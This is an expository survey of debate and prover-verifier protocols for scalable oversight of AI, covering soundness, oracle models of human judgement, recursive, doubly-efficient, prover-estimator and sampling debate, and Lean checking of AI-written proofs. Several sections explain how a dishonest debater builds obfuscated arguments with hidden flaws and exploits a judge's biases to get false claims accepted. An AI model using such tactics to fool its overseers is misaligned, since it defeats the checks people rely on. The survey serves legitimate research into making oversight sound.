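# Limits of debate and verifier-based protocols when truth cannot be fully checked

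## Judges, provers and the claims they can check

Debate and prover-verifier protocols let a weak party decide whether to accept a claim from a stronger party that may be lying. The weak party is the *judge*, or *verifier*, and the strong one is the *prover*. A judge may be a person, a short computer program or a small AI model. It counts as weak because it can check only part of the prover's case. Cryptographers and complexity theorists have studied such exchanges since 1985 as *interactive proofs*. Researchers in AI safety later applied the theory to *scalable oversight*, the practical problem of supervising AI systems whose work people could not produce themselves and often cannot review in full.

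A prover may argue alone or against an opponent. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong parties take opposite sides before the judge. The game is zero-sum, and each party is rewarded for winning, not for honesty as such. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, call the two debaters the Proposer and the Responder. The Proposer gives an answer and defends it, and the Responder argues for the opposite answer. They alternate for a fixed number of turns, and the judge then decides whether the transcript establishes the Proposer's answer. In *consultancy*, a simpler arrangement, a single strong party argues for an answer and the judge may question that party.

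### Completeness and soundness

The standard example of a claim that is hard to settle alone but easy to check with help comes from logic. The claim is that some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition on a list. For the conditions "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C", one such choice is to make A and C true and B false. Logicians call this a *satisfying assignment*. With three variables, anyone can find one by trial and error, but a hundred variables allow about 10^30 combinations, and no known method finds a satisfying assignment quickly for every list of conditions. A prover that has found one can send it to the judge, who puts in the values and checks each condition, so a thousand conditions take a thousand short steps. The check is equally reliable however the prover found the answer and whatever its reason for wanting the judge to accept it.

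Two guarantees describe what a protocol of this kind achieves. *Completeness* means that an honest party with a true claim can get it accepted. *Soundness* means that the judge rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever a dishonest party does. In symbols, with small error levels γ and δ:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover is honest, Pr[judge accepts] ≥ 1 − γ.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then for every strategy the prover might use, Pr[judge accepts] ≤ δ.

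Completeness and soundness are only useful together, because a judge can achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim. When the prover claims that a formula is satisfiable, the judge can achieve both without error by checking an assignment the prover sends, because a satisfying assignment exists exactly when the claim is true.

Soundness differs from ordinary accuracy because it must hold against every strategy a prover might use. A judge who is right about 95% of a typical batch of claims may still be wrong every time against a prover that has learned the judge's weaknesses. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points to evidence that language-model judges favour answers for their position, length or authorship. A prover could exploit any of these biases while the judge's average accuracy stayed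 fairly high.

Many protocols need the judge to check only a random part of the case. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organizer picks one at random to compare against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the prover argues. But a schedule that breaks only one of 200 requirements passes a single check 199 times in 200.

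The judge examines the claim, not the prover's internal reasoning. An AI model's account of how it reached an answer may leave out what actually influenced the answer, and a judge has no good way to tell. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a response as evidence only when it exposes the claim to a check with a known chance of failing. A clarification can help the judge choose what to examine next, but it is not evidence by itself.

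The logic example also shows why a second debater is useful. Suppose the prover claims that *no* satisfying assignment exists. No known kind of short proof works for every such claim, and failed attempts to find an assignment prove little. An opponent can refute the claim by producing one assignment that works. If the opponent produces none, the judge may conclude that none exists, provided the opponent would have been able to find one and wanted to win. With more turns, debate can address much harder questions, but it still depends on this condition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, regard the condition as the weak point of the whole approach, because debate presumes two models of equal ability, properly motivated to argue, one of which is telling the truth.

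### Four reasons why a claim may escape checking

**Cost.** Chen and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on debate. A language model drafts a long legal contract, and its developers want to know whether the draft is good so that they can train the model on the verdict. A lawyer could judge every passage, but training takes many verdicts, and nobody will pay for a full reading for each one. Nothing in the contract is hidden, so enough money would solve the problem. Most of the theory of interactive proofs aims to reach the same verdict with less checking.

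**Access.** A judge with unlimited time still cannot confirm facts that it has no means of observing. Most work on scalable oversight assumes that advanced AI is ahead of people because it can compute more, but Lechner and colleagues think it is more likely to be ahead because it has information they lack. They cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, on which a quantum version of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. They infer that no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of the hardest search problems. This inference also assumes that quantum computers cannot solve those problems efficiently, which is widely believed but unproved. Where a system seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, they suggest that it has learned something about the cases that occur in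 nature. Even if the assumption about quantum computers is wrong, a prover may have learned things about the world that the judge has not, and a longer argument then helps only if it ends in something the judge can look up or test.

**Fallible checks.** The judge may have the time and the facts and still get the check wrong. Classical theory leaves this out because its judge is an algorithm that carries out each step exactly. A human reviewer can easily compare two entries in a schedule but may not be able to keep up the attention needed to follow a long proof in one sitting. Zhang and colleagues therefore give every check two error rates. The first is the chance that a false claim passes even when the judge does everything right, and the second is the chance that the judge carries out the check incorrectly. Help from the prover can increase the second rate. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024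 fact-checking experiment in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues note that critics have often complained that debate assumes an infallible human.

For some claims, nobody has a test that all sides would accept. "This contract is fair" may lack a clear meaning, for example, whereas "This contract is free of contradictions" has a fairly clear one. Zhang and colleagues confine their model to statements that are definitely true or definitely false. They have little choice, because soundness is a guarantee about false claims and means nothing until someone has specified which claims are false. One way to do this is to define the right answer as whatever a particular person or panel would say if asked, as much of the theory of debate does.

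### Human judgement as an oracle

The classical results on interactive proofs apply to computations written out in full, so that prover and judge can argue about the steps. Nobody can write out the steps behind a lawyer's sense that a clause is ambiguous, so Chen and colleagues, like earlier debate theorists, model human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect. An oracle can also represent a large database such as the web.

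With an oracle in place, reviewing a contract becomes an ordinary computation that occasionally asks a person a yes-or-no question, such as "does clause 14 contradict clause 3?" The prover claims that this computation, run with the person's real answers, outputs "yes". Chen and colleagues write the claim as C^O(x) = 1, where x is the input (here the contract), C is the computation and O is the oracle. Without a prover's help, the judge would have to ask every question that C asks. A useful protocol lets the judge ask far fewer, so theorists evaluate protocols largely by how many oracle queries they require.

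By design, the model assumes nothing about how the oracle produces its answers, so a protocol that works for every oracle also works for human judgement, however people form their judgements. Complexity theorists say that such a protocol *relativizes*, and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to matter for AI safety. But this means the judge cannot use any shortcut that depends on seeing inside the oracle, which rules out some of the strongest classical protocols.

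In the oracle model, the human's answers define what is correct, and an efficient algorithm does the verifying. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, there is a fact of the matter, and the human does the verifying and may make mistakes. A protocol that is sound in the oracle sense protects the judge from a lying prover, but it delivers the verdict that the human's own answers would have led to, even if those answers would have been mistaken. Chen and colleagues partly address this problem. They argue that because human judgement is prone to error, a sensible computation should not change its output when a few answers change, and that designers can arrange this by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. This deals with scattered mistakes but would not correct a prejudice that all the people share.

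### The manuscripts of October 2026

Claims in mathematics can be checked more fully than those in any other subject, so mathematics is a good place to look for the limits of checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 open problems. In the announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised formal Lean versions of many of the proofs. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Mathematicians use it to write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step, and they build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already checked this way.

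A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, mostly to repair proofs or to correct and clarify statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would be found.

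Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning to use Lean, reports that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code and that around 45% of manuscripts have some. The withdrawals therefore do not count against proof checking. If anything, they support it, because a sign error that breaks an argument leaves a step that does not follow, and Lean will not compile a proof with such a step.

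A compiled Lean proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms and the definitions it uses. Lean is about as good a judge of such claims as anyone has built, but it has had a bug that compromised its soundness, and Xena acknowledges that there may be others. Checking a proof can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked for an outside look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code ran to 13 million lines and the reviewer's own computer ran out of memory. Compiling it took a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

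A compiled proof does not guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Xena illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because it is well formed, though any proof of it would fail.

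This slip is harmless because nobody could prove the resulting statement. A slip that leaves the statement true but weaker is more dangerous. If someone had corrected the handling of zero but restricted n to multiples of 4, the proof would compile, but it would establish only a case that Fermat himself could prove in the seventeenth century. Something similar can happen with no intent to deceive. Xena reports that of 290 results in the release that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so the code does not confirm the conjecture.

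A proof checker therefore moves the human's work from the proof to the statement, and how much work remains depends on the statement. The release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) observes that the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. A competent reader can check a statement that short. By contrast, a draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, with no proof attached, rests on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic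 groups, the exceptional cases in the classification, and thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable, since a garbled statement would probably be false and so unprovable, but it offers less protection against a statement that is too weak.

Lean cannot check that a formal statement matches the paper's theorem, because the theorem is in ordinary mathematical prose and Lean has only the formal version. Someone who understands both has to compare them. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Five weeks after the release, Xena found that the necessary tests had still not been done for many of the papers, though its author saw no reason to expect that any would fail.

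## How debate narrows a dispute, and how a flaw stays hidden

Few arguments outside mathematics come in a form that a computer can check line by line, so a judge with little time needs a way to choose which part of a long argument to examine. In *recursive debate*, the opponent makes that choice. One debater breaks its claim into *sub-claims* that together imply it. The opponent picks one that it says is false, the first debater breaks that one into smaller sub-claims, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle directly. The sub-claims form a tree, and the judge follows one path down it and checks only the leaf at the end.

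*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. An AI model writes a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first model traces the function's steps to show that it is right. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library. When the first model cites the library's documentation, the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version number and need not understand the rest of the code.

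Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, show the same process at work on a count of prime numbers, between debaters called Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when in fact there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to divide that half in turn. The debate might go like this:

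| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 alone | 1 | 0 |

Alice must now claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. The judge could have counted the primes up to 15 without a debate, but doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2^100 ends after 100 rounds. If Alice had given the true count at the start, she could have given true figures at every split, and Bob would have had no false figure to pick.

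Debates of this kind stay short because they never branch. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of raising the passport, she would have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The full case for the best destination includes beaches, weather and much else, but one line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about the whole case.

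### Why alternating moves reach PSPACE

Complexity theorists describe what a judge can achieve by the class of problems it can decide. They assume that the judge works in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, such a judge can decide the problems in the class P. With one message from a prover it can decide those in NP, such as whether a list of conditions has a satisfying assignment. If an opponent may answer that message, Alice wins only if she has a move that survives every possible reply. In symbols, with q for the question and H for the judge's verdict, the condition is

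∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or "there is an x such that for every y the judge says yes". Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debate can decide every problem in *PSPACE*. This class contains all the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Complexity theorists believe that it is much larger than NP.

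The halving method from the prime count explains why. A computer with limited memory may run for an enormous number of steps, but a snapshot of its memory at any moment is short enough to write down. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and writes out the snapshot at the midpoint. Bob replies either that the computer would not get from the start to that snapshot or that it would not get from there to "yes". They keep halving the disputed stretch until they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out. A computer whose whole state fits in m bits has at most 2^m different snapshots, so it either finishes within 2^m steps or repeats itself forever. About m halvings are therefore enough.

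### What the result assumes

The theorem applies to perfect play, which can require a great deal of computation. To pick the half with the wrong count, Bob has to know the true counts. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2^n takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10^15 for n = 100. The proof avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. But even then, they cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

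Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". For real debates they rely on a separate claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their small experiment, debaters chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters could not show false pixels and did not have to search a huge argument for an error, so the experiment did not test the claim where it is most doubtful.

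### Tests with human debaters

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes a harder test, in which people debated physics problems before human judges. The first judges, recruited online, often judged badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them careful judges who would still find the debate problems hard.

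At first, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers made each side state a set of claims and carried one disputed claim into the next round. Dishonest debaters also used vague wording and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the researchers introduced *cross-examination*, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy does not know which part of the argument was later disputed. Because people can't be copied, one solution for human debates was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

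These rules did not help against what Barnes and Christiano call an *obfuscated argument*, a precise argument with an error that nobody can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too large for either of them to find the few bad steps responsible. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

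The evidence consists of worked examples, with no count of how often judges reached the wrong verdict. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving and others had raised the general problem some years earlier. The new finding was that people could often construct arguments with hidden flaws in ordinary language, and that these were hard to tell from honest ones.

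### How to hide a flaw from oneself

A debater defending a false answer chooses a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the sub-claim, asserts that it supports the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano also give an exact version in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. Alice asserts:

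1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Logicians count an "if" statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, only the first assertion is false, and if A is true, only the second is. Bob knows that exactly one of them is false, but not which one.

Alice can then defend "A is true" with another uncertain statement, B. She asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' holds, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, and which one depends on B. She then splits both assertions in the same way, using a third uncertain statement. This gives four assertions, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be it. After 20 rounds of splitting, there are about a million assertions, and still only one is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either, so questioning her won't reveal it.

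### A composite number with no visible factor

An example from number theory shows how Bob can be certain that a flaw exists without being able to find it. A whole number above 1 is prime if its only factors are 1 and itself, and *composite* otherwise. One can prove that a number is composite without finding a factor. If p is a prime other than 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is composite, and this calculation doesn't use its factors 3 and 5. The Miller–Rabin test, which refines this idea, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

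Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller–Rabin primality test to show how recursive debate can fail. Take a number N that is the product of two large random primes. Alice claims that N is prime. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she only needs to divide the numbers from 2 to √N into intervals and claim that none of them contains a factor of N. Bob runs the test, which shows that N is composite, so he knows that one of her sub-claims is false. To win, he has to pick the interval that contains the factor, then the right part of that interval, and so on. If he could do this reliably, he could factor N, and no one knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses, the debate will almost certainly end at a number that does not divide N. The judge checks the division, finds that Alice was right about that number, and declares her the winner.

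Alice has the advantage here even if Bob is equally able. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and its claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie does not hold for limited ones. Alice can divide a range into intervals with almost no work, but to refute her Bob must solve one of the best-known hard problems in computing.

A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would spoil this example, but obfuscation would remain possible wherever the debaters cannot settle the sub-claims. No such method is publicly known. In late November 2026, while AI systems were solving other old problems, a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found one. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. In *Now It Can Be Told*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had heard many rumours of imminent dangers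 to current encryption but had no specific information. The Anthropic result he discussed there concerns lattice problems rather than factoring, and needs a quantum computer. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a statement by US security agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. According to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the National Security Agency did not specify the systems. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that factoring one 896-bit number in September took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time. The number in Barnes and Christiano's version of the example has 2,048 bits.

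### What the judge sees

Now suppose that Alice gives a long, sound argument, and Bob falsely claims that it contains an error he cannot locate. The judge sees almost the same debate as before. Alice says that an error is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and Bob says that it is too likely. A randomly checked leaf is certain to be true in the sound argument and almost certain to be true in the flawed one. If one leaf in a million is false, a hundred random checks would miss it 9,999 times in 10,000.

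The judge still needs a rule for debates in which nobody finds an error. If Alice wins them, she can get "N is prime" accepted, and the protocol loses soundness. If Bob wins them, he can defeat any long argument by alleging a hidden error, and the protocol loses completeness.

A judge could avoid this choice if obfuscated arguments looked different from honest ones. They do in the factoring case, which Barnes and Christiano doubt would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob's case rests on a proof that the primality test is correct, and Alice may claim that the proof contains an undetectable error. But Bob might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring N. Failure to find an error in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, whereas failure to find a factor of N would be very weak evidence that N is prime.

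The honest and dishonest physics arguments did not differ in any such obvious way. Both were long, and an error in any of many steps could overturn them. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of one honest argument and already had around 30 claims. To favour the honest side at the leaves, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to ask. A rule against long, fragile arguments would therefore have rejected the honest ones too.

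The judge also cannot require debaters to argue the way they actually think. An honest expert may have reached the answer by a shortcut that a lay judge has no reason to trust, and must then build a longer argument without it. From solving many similar problems, the expert may also sense that an opponent's approach is suspect but be unable to explain why.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic about debate. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*, which are claims for which a prover can write out a complete proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. Such a proof may still be far too long for a person to read. But with enough computing power to check that many steps, a complicated debate is unnecessary. Each side could write out its whole argument, and a model trained to imitate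 a human checker could go through it.

Random checks can work better when an argument is robust, meaning that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. A later protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), has the debaters write out the argument in full. Another, prover-estimator debate, keeps the recursion but can accept only arguments that would still hold if the probabilities of their sub-claims changed slightly.

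## How many checks it takes to catch a hidden flaw

A judge can settle a debate by reading very little, even when finding the flaw takes a huge amount of work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge has to read. The computation being debated is laid out as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and three bits from Alice: the gate's output and its two inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in total. For a billion gates, the total is 33.

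These totals leave out Bob's work in finding the bad gate, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume both debaters have unlimited computing power. For real debaters, this search takes the most computation, and a useful protocol has to keep it within their limits.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024), one debater, Alice, writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other, Bob, goes through them and points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, each debater's work grows only slightly faster than T. The number of questions the judge asks a person stays the same however large T is. An honest debater who does this much work wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

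Alice cannot hide a flaw here, because she must explain every sub-claim. To defend "N is prime" by claiming that no interval contains a factor, she would have to write out every division up to √N, which she could never finish for a number with hundreds of digits.

Bob has to know what a person would say about each step without asking. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters can predict human answers very accurately, though they concede that this may overestimate AI systems. This lets the debaters rely on their own predictions for nearly all the steps, so training requires human judgement only on the disputed one. After training, the debate runs without any human judgement, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

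The protocol covers any claim that a person with enough time and care could verify by reading the full argument. This includes cases where Alice has to justify a plan she thought of herself. It excludes claims whose arguments are too long for anyone to write out, which recursive debate was meant to handle. For the large software change in the previous section, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer each plausible objection in advance.

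Human answers also vary from person to person, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as partly random and require the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if each answer's probability shifts by at most a small amount, the probability of the final verdict shifts by at most K times that amount. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

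The number of questions now grows with K², though still not with the length of the argument. If K is as large as the square root of T, the judge saves no work. Even with K = 1, the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to test whether Alice's prediction is accurate to within one part in 600. The constants in the paper's formal Lean version are different, and a practical system would probably use a rougher test.

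### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, returns to a branching tree of sub-claims but does not ask Bob to find the false one. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true. Alice then picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. In each round, she earns a reward if Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction she named, with a larger reward for a larger contradiction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

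In the factoring example, suppose Alice defends "N is prime" by claiming that none of ten intervals contains a factor, although N is composite. Bob can't find the factor, but he can say that exactly one interval contains it and that each is equally likely. He then gives each of Alice's sub-claims a 90% chance of being true and her conclusion a 0% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an interval without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that interval into ten, his next estimates will probably be off by about one point. Her reward gets smaller as his error does, so hiding the flaw earns her almost nothing.

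A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a sound argument. If N is prime, he can still say that one of the ten intervals contains a factor. His estimate for each interval is again off by only ten points, but his verdict on N is completely wrong. The protocol therefore rewards only arguments in which small errors cannot add up like this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step of an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. When ten sub-claims must all hold, ρ is 10. Arguments that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ.

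With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims expects a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If she lies on some questions, Bob can, with the right strategy, limit her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Stability matters only for completeness, since a false argument loses on average even if it is unstable, but a true argument may also lose if Alice can't find a stable version of it.

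This guarantee has several weaknesses:

- It holds on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong.
- Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. In training, Bob would need several updates for each of Alice's.
- The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. For 10 sub-claims this is about a billion, and for 99 it is about 10^89.
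- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical way to find it. It builds the strategy step by step, and each step uses the true answers, which nobody has.

An earlier preprint also contained an error in the main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the revised paper, which appeared in July 2026, uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

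### Fractional block sensitivity

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen also published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent, Alice, that has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The parties agree to accept the claim if most published papers in the field are correct and support the assumption.

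Suppose there are 99 such papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support her. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false one, even if he has no idea which ones are false. If Alice claims the support of only 50 papers, one false sub-claim is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. If the rule is that all 99 papers must support her, the chance can be as low as one in 99.

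*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this calculation to any rule for combining sub-claims. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims such that reversing all their answers reverses the conclusion. Any 17 of Alice's 66 supporting papers form one. A simple measure of fragility is the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side without overlapping, which is three here, with 15 papers left over. The fractional version also counts parts of blocks. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B and solves a *linear program*, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints:

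maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,
with every w_B ≥ 0, and with the blocks that contain any one sub-claim having a total weight of at most 1.

The maximum for Alice's 66 papers is 66/17, or about 3.9. Every linear program of this kind has a second form, called its dual, with the same solution value. The dual gives a weight t_i to each sub-claim i:

minimise Σ t_i over all sub-claims i,
with every t_i ≥ 0, and with the sub-claims in each sensitive block having a total weight of at least 1.

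The dual describes how Bob can divide his attention so that some of it falls on every fatal set of errors. In the example, he gives a weight of 1/17 to each of the 66 papers and zero to the other 33. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all the weights add up to 66/17.

The best weights are often unequal. Suppose a conclusion requires A to be true and at least one of B and C to be true, and Alice says that all three are. Her argument fails if A is false or if B and C are both false. The best weights are 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C, which add up to 2, so Bob should check A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Whichever way the argument fails, he has at least an even chance of picking a false sub-claim.

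Complexity theorists studied this number before anyone applied it to debate. Kulkarni and Tal note in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2013) that it equals, up to a constant factor, the average number of entries a randomised checker must look up to verify an untrusted input. The checker must always accept the input if every entry is as stated, and reject it at least half the time if the entries differ in a way that changes the result.

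### The sampling protocol

The protocol of Li and colleagues sets a maximum sensitivity ρ and repeats the following steps for d levels:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. Under the agreed rule, her answers must imply the answer she gave for the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity at her answers. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
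3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i. It becomes the current claim.

After the last level, a human judges the one sub-claim that remains. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong. The correct answers to her sub-claims would imply the opposite conclusion, so the sub-claims that she answered wrongly form a sensitive block. The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a wrongly answered sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at every level, so a false claim loses with probability at least

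1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^(−d).

An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims and keep every split within the limit always wins.

The number of levels makes a large difference. The table compares some cases with 99 sub-claims at every split and five levels.

| Alice's claim about the 99 sub-claims | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | ρ^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hold; a majority is enough | 50 | 1.98 | about 30 |
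| 66 hold; a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | about 880 |
| 55 hold; a majority is enough | 6 | 9.2 | about 65,000 |
| 50 hold; a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | about 310 million |
| All hold; all are necessary | 1 | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

If the rules set ρ at 4, so that a two-thirds majority passes, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4^5) chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times brings the chance of missing a false claim below 1%, and each repetition ends in at most one human judgement. If all 99 sub-claims must hold at every level, the same assurance would take about 44 billion repetitions. Checking every leaf of the tree would be less work, since there are about 9.5 billion (99^5).

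Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for any of these trees. But Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion leaves, and Bob would have to go through them. The sampling protocol uses more human judgement and saves the debaters most of this work.

It also improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee applies to each question separately and Bob can follow the same sampling rule whatever Alice does. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy* for both players, so neither can do better by departing from it, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though their paper is purely theoretical.

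### Which arguments are robust enough

The sampling protocol and prover-estimator debate accept exactly the same arguments, because a step is ρ-stable when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ. Chen and colleagues use a related kind of robustness to check a single prover without an opponent. For all three methods, the question is how many useful arguments meet the condition.

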